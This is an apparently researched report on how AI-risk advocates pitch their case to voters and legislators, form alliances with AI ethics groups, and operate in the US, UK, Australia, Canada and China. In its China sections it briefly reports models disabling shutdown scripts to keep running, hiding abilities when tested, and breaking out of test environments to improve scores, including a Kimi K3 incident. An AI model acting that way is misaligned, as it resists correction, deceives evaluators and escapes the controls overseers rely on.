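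### The message test of November 2025

The most direct comparison of these arguments is in *From catastrophic to concrete*, the paper on mobilising the public by CFG and two other organisations. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. They then asked 1,063 people in the United States which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative.

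Each person answered 15 questions. Each question showed four of the 18 messages at random, and the person picked the most and least persuasive, so each message appeared about 3,500 times. The simplest way to score such a test is to subtract a message's "least" picks from its "most" picks. A message picked as most persuasive in 40 of 100 showings and least persuasive in 15 would score +25. This method forces people to choose between messages, whereas Hoes and Gilardi's participants could rate every risk equally high.

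Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which were also the most consistent. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People more often picked inequality, mental health and existential risk as least persuasive, and existential risk came last overall. It was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds placed it fourth of six. A message's theme mattered more than its presentation.

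The researchers suggest three reasons. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage more with things they can relate to their own lives. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence that these tendencies affect how people respond to AI. They also found that few people searched Google for "AI extinction", even after the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot.

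Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public concern about AI risk, and a third works for the campaign agency Blue State. Organisations like these would run the kind of public campaign the paper recommends. But the authors also want strong rules on catastrophic risk and write that they "were all moved to action by the early warnings of mortal danger". Their result went against that experience, so it is less likely that they simply found what they hoped to find.

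The test has other weaknesses. It only ranks messages against each other, so the last-placed theme might still persuade many people. Nobody checked whether respondents went on to sign or write anything. The researchers' focus groups also cast some doubt on the winning theme, because people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected the threat to politics. They thought it was up to them to retrain.

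The interviews ended on 21 October 2025, the day before the Future of Life Institute published its superintelligence statement and almost 11 months before Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Public attention to AI risk "surged" after the resignation, according to *AISN #81*, a Center for AI Safety newsletter (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Arguments about existential risk might therefore do better in a new test.

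### Voters and legislators

ControlAI had more success raising the risk of extinction. Its advisers discussed it openly with British legislators, and almost half of those they briefed signed a statement that mentions it. This is consistent with the American test, because the two audiences heard the argument in different circumstances. Survey respondents saw one short message next to three others, while legislators who had agreed to a meeting got 45 minutes, a list of eminent scientists who shared the concern, and a chance to ask questions. Legislators are also responsible for dangers to the whole country. Signing gave them something to do about this one, whereas a voter who reads that humanity may die out has no obvious next step.

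The two results also measure different things. The American test shows which argument people preferred, whereas ControlAI recorded who signed after hearing one argument. ControlAI's record shows that plain talk of extinction can work on legislators, but nobody knows whether a briefing about jobs would have won more signatures, because its advisers didn't give one to a comparable group.

A campaign could therefore talk to voters about jobs and to legislators about extinction. But legislators also see what a campaign tells voters, and opponents could accuse it of hiding its real aim. Some safety advocates would rather not involve the public at all, because they fear it would demand bad laws. In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the safety researcher Katja Grace (2026) describes colleagues who seem to think of the public as "a kind of wild and crazy god". Grace herself thinks involving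 the public is not very dangerous.

National security arguments have done better with governments than they did in the message test, where the weapons theme appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest respondents. When the British and American governments changed the tasks of their testing institutes, both institutes kept their work on weapons and cyberattacks. These arguments can also work against the people who use them. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that limits on chip exports are mostly about competition with China, but that talk of an AI cold war recasts them as a safety measure. Fear of extinction then raises the stakes of that competition, and the added tension may increase the danger as much as reduce it. This is a particular problem for advocates who want China to sign a treaty on superintelligence.

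Campaigns about concrete harms might also lead to rules that reduce catastrophic risk. The message-test paper gives the example of chatbot-related suicides. A legislature could respond to them by requiring tests before release, independent audits, clear liability and whistleblower protection, all of which would also help against catastrophic risk. But it could just as easily stop at age limits for chatbots. The paper accepts that getting the broader rules depends on campaigners pressing for them, which means working with people who came to the issue because of the suicides.

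### Agreeing on a measure for different reasons

Stix and Maas borrowed from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people who disagree about principles adopt a specific measure together and leave the principles unsettled. Such an agreement makes sense when the underlying dispute is unlikely to end soon and a practical problem is urgent. As an example, they cite the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments with very different beliefs adopted. In AI policy, the unresolved dispute is over how likely AI is to escape human control, and legislators cannot wait for researchers to settle it.

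Stix and Maas also offer examples from the history of science. In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed anti-ballistic missile systems kept to a few concrete goals they agreed on, and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, argued publicly in the early 2000s over what the technology could do, and Stix and Maas think the researchers missed a chance to engage politicians in developing it responsibly. These are a few selected cases, and the missile treaty also depended on what the United States and the Soviet Union wanted.

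An audit law shows how such an agreement could work. Suppose a legislature requires each frontier developer to admit an independent auditor every year. The auditor may examine the company's models, training records and incident log, and must publish a summary.

| Part of the law | What AI ethics advocates get | What AI safety advocates get |
|---|---|---|
| Access to models | Error rates for different groups of people | Tests of whether a model helps with weapons or evades its supervisors |
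| Training records | Evidence of personal data, copied work and poor treatment of data workers | Evidence of dangerous material in the data and of how the company trains for safety |
| Incident log | Cases of people whom the system has already harmed | Early signs that models break out of their limits |
| Published summary | Facts that unions, journalists and injured people can use | A check on whether the company keeps its safety promises |

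Neither group has to accept the other's forecast to support this law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed something close to it in September 2026. He wanted frontier companies to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops (Huamani, 2026, *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*). Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to it. Evaluators with that much access could investigate bias as well as loss of control, if instructed to.

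The disagreement would return when legislators filled in the details. Safety advocates might accept a law that covers only the largest models, but the hiring software that worries ethics advocates is often much smaller. Safety advocates might also want to keep the results of weapons tests secret, while ethics advocates want as much as possible published. If the law required only a few tests, both groups would have to say which risks matter most.

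Stix and Maas recognise that partners who have not discussed their deeper differences cannot know in advance which new question will break their agreement. The partners might also settle too early on one policy when further discussion would have led them to a better one. The worst result would be agreement on a vague principle such as "responsible AI", which commits nobody to anything and makes the remaining differences harder to discuss.

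"Safety" can have the same effect. Wang calls it a "boundary object", something that several communities can share while each understands it differently. President Biden's 2023 executive order put civil rights, lost jobs and biological security under that heading. But a model could have met the requirements of California's SB 1047, a bill about catastrophes, while failing those of the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treats discrimination as a safety problem.

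The EU's AI Act shows how a broad term can later fail one member of an alliance. Discrimination fitted the Act's definition of "systemic risk", but the experts who wrote the code of practice could still drop it from the compulsory list. This would have been harder if the Act itself had required developers to test for discrimination.

### The campaign against blocking state laws

The largest test of such an alliance began in May 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the ban to federal broadband money. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general from both parties, 17 Republican governors, unions, the children's group Common Sense Media, the AI Now Institute, safety groups such as Encode AI and Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), and Steve Bannon. Amodei opposed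 the ban in a New York Times article.

They had little in common except that they wanted to keep state laws. Governors objected to the federal government taking power from the states. Common Sense Media wanted to keep rules that protect children, and unions those that protect workers. Safety advocates had bills on frontier AI pending in California and New York. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, wanted to keep her state's law restricting AI imitations of musicians' voices.

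Blackburn negotiated a five-year ban with Senator Ted Cruz, with exceptions for children and performers, but then abandoned the deal. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 for her amendment to remove the ban. The vote makes the alliance look broader than it was, because even Cruz, who had championed the ban, voted to remove it once it was clear the ban would lose.

The industry's allies soon tried again, and by early December the Center for AI Safety described a "revived push" in *AI Safety Newsletter #66*. An attempt to add the ban to the annual defence bill failed, but on 11 December President Trump signed an executive order that set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also asked officials to draft a federal law overriding state AI laws except those on child safety. Such an exception could split the alliance, because children's groups would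 no longer have their own laws to defend.

Congress tested the alliance again in July 2026 with the FRONTIER Act, which would have overridden state laws on catastrophic risk but left most state laws on present harms in place. Consumer and children's groups had little to lose from the bill, but Consumer Reports and Common Sense Media still signed the safety groups' September letter asking the Senate to leave state powers alone.

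The alliance lasted more than a year after the vote and got much of what it wanted. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in November Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act that sets a federal minimum and lets states go further. California meanwhile proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors inside AI laboratories, the kind of state measures that safety advocates had wanted to protect.

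Anthropic is the clearest case of an ally that moved away from advocates. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that the company's leaked draft bill of October 2026 would have overridden significant parts of state law. The change is smaller than it seems, because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, mainly objected in 2025 that Congress would block state laws without replacing them with a national standard. The draft would have created one, though critics thought it too weak.

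Such an alliance is easier to hold together than one trying to pass something new. Its members only had to agree that states should keep their powers, and each could still use those powers for its own purposes. They did not have to decide whether a legislature should deal first with biased software or with loss of control.

### Restrain every developer or help the most careful one

Safety advocates have had more trouble agreeing among themselves. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, November 2026) described a dispute over whether to persuade developers to stop advancing AI or to keep the developers considered most responsible in the lead. Hendrycks is not neutral, since he directs the Center for AI Safety, which organised a public statement against Anthropic later that month.

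In an October reply to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Amodei made the case for leading in AI development. In his "race to the top" strategy, one company shows that it can build AI responsibly and still succeed, so that customers, staff and governments expect the same of its rivals. He has concluded that this works much better when the company is at the frontier. The promise of access for outside evaluators fits the theory, because Amodei proposed it and OpenAI agreed to it too. However, OpenAI may have agreed because it was under public pressure that month to show that it took safety seriously.

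Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt Anthropic, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and the draft bill. Amodei called four of them ordinary business and agreed that Anthropic could have handled three others better, including the bill. He then listed safety measures that had cost the company money: putting strong biological safeguards on its models, delaying its Mythos model, supporting limits on chip exports, and refusing to sell to companies based in China. He also said Anthropic had argued for a stronger version of California's SB 53 than the one that passed.

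The two remaining items on Calvin's list concerned the company's internal rules, which Amodei defended as necessary for flexibility. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable. In February 2026 the company had dropped the policy's commitment to pause on its own if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. It argued that one developer pausing while less careful ones continued "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted by Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*).

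That argument is plausible, but it weakens the case for a race to the top, in which a careful leader is supposed to pull its rivals up to its own standard. Anthropic decided that its rivals' behaviour prevented it from keeping one of its most important standards. People who want to restrain all developers have a related problem. Until a government makes every company stop, they can mainly pressure the companies that care about their reputation for safety, and those are probably the ones they would least like to fall behind.

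The two sides also disagree about how hard it is to make advanced AI safe. Mowshowitz says Anthropic looks very good if the kind of careful work it already does can solve the problem. If the problem is much harder, a careful leader will reach the dangerous point only slightly better prepared than a careless one. Grace adds that doing too little would be far worse than doing too much, and that even badly designed rules would mostly just slow AI down. She thinks a halt to AI development would be unlikely to last for an extremely long time. This is less reassuring to anyone who thinks China would use the time to take the lead.

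### The November statement against Anthropic

The dispute became much more public on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's initial public offering. The Center for AI Safety organised the "MisAnthropic Statement", which says that Anthropic warns of "recursively self-improving AI", meaning AI that builds better AI, "yet races to build it first". *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) calls this attempt "reckless". *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the organisers also accused Anthropic of presenting self-improvement to investors as an advantage, weakening its scaling policy and lobbying to weaken safety bills.

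Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #86* that more than 1,000 people had signed within a week. They included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, as well as AI ethicists and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible. Hendrycks said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but recognised the danger of a company that equates its own dominance with the greater good.

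The statement is another case of people agreeing for different reasons, but it lacks the specific measure that Stix and Maas recommend. Someone who wants to stop AI development and someone who wants to speed it up can both distrust one powerful company, but they could not write a bill together. The statement urges people to reject what it describes as Anthropic's attempt to amass power, and does not call for a bill.

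The next day, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters, including Coxon, called more specifically for a ban on recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan (2026) in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*. Legislators had already begun to address self-improvement. Trahan's new bill includes it as a category of catastrophic risk, and the draft SAFE AI Act would in effect let officials forbid it.

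Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". An Anthropic spokesperson, defending the company's approach in general, said it had tried to "make safety something on which AI companies compete" and remained true to its vision.

The split could weaken safety advocates in Congress. Anthropic is the main known donor to Public First, so a legislator may now hear from one safety group that takes the company's money and another that calls the company unsafe. But the statement also makes it harder for conservatives to claim, as they have for months, that the groups warning about AI are allies of Anthropic, because the people behind it tried to spoil the company's share sale.

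### Why AI ethics advocates keep their distance

Many AI ethics advocates think the extinction argument leaves out who gets hurt. Wang sums up their objection as "safety for whom?" A warning about all of humanity implies that everyone is equally at risk, but automated hiring and welfare systems have mostly harmed women, minorities and the poor. These systems often cause this harm while working as designed, so making them more reliable would not help. These advocates want the people affected to have a say, and they want stronger employment law and bans on some uses of AI.

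Ethics advocates also distrust the companies that talk most about safety. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, said that since its first safety policy Anthropic had focused too much on possible catastrophes and too little on harm from current AI, such as ordinary chatbot errors. In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Khlaaf said the company was dropping a "veneer of safety". People who believe that extinction warnings mainly advertise AI companies' products would see appearing beside safety groups as adding to the advertising. The November statement shows that many safety advocates now distrust Anthropic too, but for racing towards a danger that ethics advocates often consider imaginary.

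Ethics groups have another reason to be cautious about joint measures with safety advocates. Britain's testing institute dropped bias from the risks it covers, and the EU's code dropped discrimination, but both kept loss of control. Safety advocates do not seem to have asked for either change, but an ethics group that backs a joint measure has good reason to worry that officials may cut its part when they want a shorter list. It would also have much less money than its partner.

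The strategy behind the message test could make this worse. It is to campaign on jobs and children, partly because this can lead to rules against catastrophe. To someone who has spent years on the problem of biased software, that may look like using other people's injuries to promote a different cause. An independent audit would still help an injured person, whatever its supporters' motives, but only if it covers the injury. The frontier bills before Congress in December 2026 contain little of their own on present harms.

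Ethics advocates have still worked alongside safety advocates on particular laws. Both wanted the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, and both opposed the proposed ban on state AI laws in 2025. Ethics advocates could take these positions for their own reasons, without endorsing a warning about extinction.

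## Advocacy in Australia, Canada and China

American and British advocates work close to the leading AI companies. A senator can summon a chief executive, and a researcher who resigns from one of the companies can testify within weeks. Australian advocates, by contrast, want rules for models that foreign companies build. Canada has some of the world's most respected AI scientists but only one prominent developer of large language models, Cohere. China has several leading developers, but nobody there can campaign openly for the government to restrain them. Concern about catastrophic risk reaches Chinese officials mainly through scientists and institutes with ties to the state.

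### Australia: an institute without a law

Australia's best-known case of harm by automated decisions, the government's "Robodebt" scheme, involved fairly simple software. It estimated welfare recipients' fortnightly income from yearly tax records, then demanded repayments from hundreds of thousands of people, many of whom owed nothing. A royal commission condemned the scheme in July 2023 and called for new rules on automated decisions, but AI safety advocates had no comparable scandal to cite for the risks that concerned them.

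That June, the government asked the public how it should regulate AI and received more than 500 submissions. During the consultation, Australians for AI Safety, a coalition of researchers and campaigners, wrote an open letter asking the industry minister, Ed Husic, to accept that AI could have catastrophic or existential consequences and to deal with these alongside present risks. Good Ancestors, a charity run by the former public servant Greg Sadler, has since done much of the routine work of writing submissions and meeting politicians.

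In September 2024 Husic's department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails". Companies would have had to test their systems, keep people in control of them and let anyone affected challenge the results. The department wanted the guardrails to cover uses of AI that could seriously harm people's rights, health or safety. It also wanted to include advanced general-purpose models, because nobody can foresee everything they might do. One law would thus have helped both people wrongly refused loans by software and people worried about loss of control. That November a Senate committee backed a dedicated AI law for the whole economy and asked the government to list general-purpose models as high-risk.

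Before the May 2025 election, Australians for AI Safety published a second letter with two main demands: a national safety institute and an AI law with mandatory guardrails. The government met the first demand.

| Request | Who made it | What the government did |
|---|---|---|
| A national AI safety institute | Australians for AI Safety | Announced one in November 2025, with A$29.9 million |
| A law with mandatory guardrails | Australians for AI Safety; the Senate committee | Proposed guardrails in 2024, dropped them in December 2025 |
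| General-purpose models treated as high-risk | The Senate committee | Dropped along with the guardrails |

In August 2025 the Productivity Commission, which advises the government on the economy, estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to economic activity over a decade. It recommended pausing work on the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws already covered the risks. Husic had lost his post after the election, and his successor, Tim Ayres, published a National AI Plan on 2 December 2025 that relied on existing laws.

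The institute is weak evidence of the letter's influence, because Australia had already signed a statement supporting such institutes at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The advocates probably helped by reminding ministers of the statement, much as ControlAI reminded Labour MPs of their party's promise. An institute was also the easier request to grant, since it costs about £15 million and imposes no requirements on companies. The guardrails for general-purpose models would have applied almost entirely to foreign companies, which might have withheld new products from such a small market.

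Catastrophic risk thus became a concern of an official body in Australia. Advocates focused on present harms lost the same guardrails, so neither group gained at the other's expense, but those focused on present harms did better with narrower laws. In 2024 Parliament made it a crime to share sexual deepfakes without consent. It also passed a privacy law that takes full effect on 10 December 2026. From then, organisations must disclose in their privacy policies how they use personal information in automated decisions that significantly affect people.

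### Canada: a respected scientist and a failed bill

The Canadian government introduced its Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared, as part of a larger privacy bill. The original text dealt mostly with biased results and other harm to individuals. In late 2023 the industry minister, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed adding duties for developers of general-purpose systems.

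Yoshua Bengio, who founded the Mila research institute in Montreal, wanted the act passed quickly. He and more than 70 other researchers and executives had urged Parliament to support it in April 2023, and he repeated the advice to a House of Commons committee in February 2024. Unions and civil rights groups wanted the government to withdraw it and start again, partly because officials had written it with little public consultation. Someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years has good reason to accept an imperfect law now and amend it later, but people already subject to automated decisions had more reason to fear that Parliament would pass weak protections and move on. Neither side got what it wanted, because the bill lapsed when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau suspended Parliament on 6 January 2025.

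Bengio kept his standing with the government after the bill. He had co-chaired its advisory council on AI, and in January 2025 the government chose him to lead a new advisory group on safe and secure AI. It had also opened a Canadian AI Safety Institute in November 2024, with C$50 million over five years. *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) groups the Canadian institute with the French and Indian ones as coalitions of existing organisations, unlike the new agencies that Britain and the United States built.

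Even so, the government's priorities moved away from Bengio's. In June 2025 Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, said he would avoid "over-indexing on warnings and regulation". That September he announced a task force and a "30-day sprint" to shape a national AI strategy, according to McKelvey's article in the Hill Times. The sprint left advocates little time to organise a response.

### ControlAI's briefings in Ottawa

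ControlAI brought its method of briefing legislators one by one to Canada with a single employee, Samuel Buteau, who had worked with Bengio at Mila. According to lgonza's evaluation, which uses ControlAI's data, one employee met 100 lawmakers in about nine months. ControlAI's own, slightly later figure is more than 120 in just over nine months, including 34 in February 2026 alone. Those 120 make up more than a quarter of Canada's 343 MPs and 105 senators. Buteau met more legislators a month than the whole British team, though he could copy a method his colleagues had spent a year working out.

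The Canadian campaign also asks for more than the British one. According to ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*, signatories want Canada to negotiate a "trust but verify" agreement to ban superintelligence worldwide. The British statement did not mention a ban, so a Canadian signature is better evidence of support for one. Supporters include the Liberal MP Judy Sgro, several Conservatives and the Bloc Québécois MP Martin Champoux, who signed on behalf of all his party's MPs. AI Governance Tracker's *ControlAI Canada Campaign Statement on Superintelligent AI* also lists Steven Guilbeault, a former environment minister. Because one signature can represent a whole party, nobody can calculate a success rate per meeting as the evaluators did for Britain.

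Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, wrote in March 2026 that the group's work had "led to a series of hearings on AI risk and superintelligence". Its staff have appeared before two Senate and two House committees. Miotti also lists witnesses from allied groups, including Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international halt to the development of superintelligence.

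The dates make part of this claim doubtful. The evaluation appeared in about May 2026, so briefings that began nine months earlier would have started around August 2025. The House industry committee adopted the motion for its AI study on 22 September 2025, according to the record of a later meeting (House of Commons of Canada, 2026). ControlAI could have met few MPs by then, and the study covered the opportunities, risks and regulation of AI in strategic industries and did not focus particularly on superintelligence. ControlAI more likely got its witnesses into the study than prompted it.

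The case for influence is stronger at the House ethics committee, whose study Bloc MP Luc Thériault helped bring about. His party now backs ControlAI's statement, though this doesn't show whether a briefing persuaded him to seek the study. Connor Leahy, ControlAI's US director, told the committee that Canada should prevent the development of superintelligence on its soil. He argued that such a system could overpower even the country's national security apparatus. In testimony published by the House of Commons of Canada, the next speaker, Gabriel Alfour, said he had helped found ControlAI, so both men came from the same small network.

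Another witness combined the two agendas in testimony to the House of Commons of Canada. The witness wanted Canada to prepare an AI treaty that the United States and China might sign once a crisis had left them no alternative. The witness also asked for measures that would be worth having even without a treaty: help for displaced workers, a ban on deepfakes and nationwide public hearings.

The hearings might have taken some committee time away from present harms. One committee that heard ControlAI was studying how AI affects human rights and economic security, especially for vulnerable groups and people's right to work (Senate of Canada, 2026). But nobody has counted the hours spent on extinction or named a witness who lost a place. On 15 April 2026, the Senate's transport and communications committee heard Leahy alongside Emily Laidlaw, a law professor who specialises in cybersecurity (Senate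 of Canada, 2026), so extinction did not dominate at least that meeting.

Canada, like Australia, got as far as an official body, and did so before ControlAI arrived. The briefings themselves have produced access, signatures and testimony. AIDA's general protections against present harms did not become law, although federal departments have had to assess the impact of their own automated decision systems since 2020. In December 2025 the government introduced a criminal justice bill that would outlaw sharing sexual deepfakes. The next test is a third Senate committee's report on AI, due by 31 December 2026, which covers ethics and privacy as well as safety.

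### China: scientists in place of campaigners

A campaign like ControlAI's would be impossible in China. Foreign charities must register with the police and find an official sponsor, and legislators do not publicly sign petitions against government policy. Singer and colleagues describe academics as one of the main channels through which policy ideas reach the leadership. They trace interest in catastrophic risk to a small group of Chinese scientists in the late 2010s, and think international events such as the Bletchley summit later helped make the subject respectable.

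Yi Zeng, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement of 2023. That July he told the UN Security Council that AI posed a risk of human extinction, according to MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). A year later Andrew Yao, China's only Turing Award winner, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, publicly called for a Chinese AI safety institute. ChinaTalk's *Where's China's AI Safety Institute?* also cites that summer's decision by a Communist Party plenum, a meeting of the party's top officials, which called for AI safety oversight in a passage about natural disasters and other large threats to the public.

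The scientists got something like an institute in February 2025, when the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared on the sidelines of the Paris summit. Its leading figures include Yao, the policy scholar Xue Lan and the former deputy foreign minister Fu Ying. It mainly represents China in international discussions and advises the government. Unlike the British institute, it does not test models itself, though some of its member organisations do. Geopolitechs describes it as a loose network without a secretariat. Singer and colleagues suspect that one member, a government industrial research body with little connection to AI safety, may be there to speak for economic development.

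Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that promotes AI safety, works through partnerships with such institutions. In July 2025, it and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory published a plan for managing frontier risks and results from model tests. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* finds less progress among companies. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known developers, did not join that summer's round of voluntary safety commitments, and none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. Compliance was also uneven in other countries.

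Western warnings also reach Chinese readers directly, with some edits. A financial news service translated nearly all of an essay by Anthropic's Dario Amodei but left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat. A recruitment firm's translation of another text replaced the party's name with "large state entities". AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports one view that the publishers are probably censoring themselves. These edits may help the argument about loss of control spread, because readers can take it seriously without also accepting criticism of the party.

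### Loss of control in official Chinese texts

References to AI escaping human control have become more frequent and more specific since 2024. The first four entries come from *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times.

| Date | Text | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | First AI Safety Governance Framework | Future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control |
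| September 2025 | Second framework | A sudden leap in intelligence might come first; "preventing loss of control" becomes a principle |
| May 2026 | Guidelines on AI agents | Developers should be able to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour |
| July 2026 | Speech by President Xi Jinping | AI should "always remain under human control" |
| September 2026 | Third framework | Concern about AI that improves itself; examples of models evading controls |
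| November 2026 | Essay in the party journal *Qiushi* | Frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and might threaten human survival |

The third framework came out on 14 September 2026, according to *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026), an announcement by the state news agency Xinhua. A national standards committee, TC260, wrote it with research institutes and companies under the guidance of China's internet regulator. The frameworks are guidance and carry no penalties. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) calls promoting innovation the first priority, but it also recommends that China study shared international rules for catastrophic AI risks.

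One box in the document gives examples of unexpected behaviour. Some models had altered or disabled a shutdown script so they could keep working after an order to shut down. Others had hidden their abilities when they detected a test, or broken out of a test environment into outside systems to improve their scores. The first example closely matches an experiment that the American nonprofit Palisade Research published in 2025, and the last resembles the OpenAI incident of July 2026. TC260 names no sources beyond industry reports. Still, the examples suggest research by Western safety advocates has reached the people who write official Chinese guidance, even though those advocates cannot lobby them.

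### The *Qiushi* essay of November 2026

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's main theoretical journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") by Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan wrote that frontier models already show signs of breaking free from human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and might even threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026) reports in *Trump on superintelligence* that Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet.

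That post also gives reasons for caution. Some Chinese readers take the phrase for "intelligence explosion" more loosely, to mean a burst of progress, and the essay may express the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. The journal did stand by the wording, repeating the passage on its website eleven days later in Qiushi's *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), a shorter article about the same challenges.

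Qing Yuan asks governments to keep AI under human control through law, monitoring, early warnings and emergency plans, while leaving industry room to experiment. The essay does not propose slowing AI down. It recommends that countries first cooperate on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, to build trust. Under that plan, countries would take up the subject of losing control of AI late, which is a problem if the danger is as close as the essay implies.

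Qing Yuan's essay discusses present harms in the same paragraph as the threat to human survival. It says manipulation through deepfakes and biased algorithms is already a real threat, then describes AI-assisted attacks on water and power systems and the risk that automated weapons could escalate a war. It also objects that a few rich countries hold most of the world's large models and investment.

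### Agreement is not proof of influence

MIRI's collection of Chinese statements shows that many officials and scientists say they worry about loss of control, but it doesn't show why they say so, and MIRI was looking for encouraging examples. The best evidence of influence is the history of CnAISDA, because some of the scientists who called for an institute now help to lead one, with apparent government support. Singer and colleagues add that a speech by Xi in 2025 suggests the group may be affecting the leadership's thinking. But they attribute the government's backing mostly to its wish to take part in international discussions, and it could have wanted that without sharing the scientists' fears.

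The party also had its own reasons to talk about control. In September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay on six kinds of AI risk, beginning with political security. He feared that a convincing fake recording of a senior leader could cause unrest. In *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, SCSP (2026) argues that China's main dispute is over control and speed, between officials who want to protect the party's authority and those who want rapid adoption. SCSP responds to Xi's calls for human control by asking, "whose control?" The group promotes American competitiveness against China, so it may be inclined to doubt Chinese motives, but its question is fair because the Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security.

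The wording of the 2024 framework is harder to explain by the party's usual concerns. It describes an AI that copies itself and seeks power, which is a standard example in AI safety research. A security ministry worried about unrest would more naturally write about rumours and hostile foreigners. This suggests that researchers shaped the text, but only the drafting records could show which ones. Later events also gave officials their own reasons to worry about AI. In August 2026 a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, got around the restrictions of a test environment at Britain's AI Security Institute.

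Governments that agree AI is dangerous still disagree about what to do. When Amodei proposed a coordinated slowdown in September 2026, China's foreign ministry called such talk "fearmongering" and state media described it as a Cold War tactic. Within days, China published the third framework, with its warning about self-improving AI. Chinese officials can warn about the danger and still reject Amodei's proposal, because a slowdown would preserve American companies' lead and Amodei also supports limits on chip sales to China. At their Washington summit later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, but neither promised to slow down. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", while China's short account gave few details.

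An official body in China has taken up the concern, though in a weaker form than in Britain. CnAISDA has no testing role of its own, but preventing loss of control is now part of TC260's regular work. The May 2026 agent guidelines come closest to a rule, but they deal mostly with systems that misbehave in ordinary use. According to SCSP, the scientists and institutes that focus on frontier risk have far less authority than the security and industrial ministries.

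China has gone much further on present harms. Binding rules have covered recommendation algorithms since 2022 and deepfakes and chatbots since 2023, and have required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025. They require providers to prevent discrimination and to protect delivery workers from punishing schedules set by software. Providers must also suppress content that the party considers a threat, and the people affected have no independent organisations to press for different rules.
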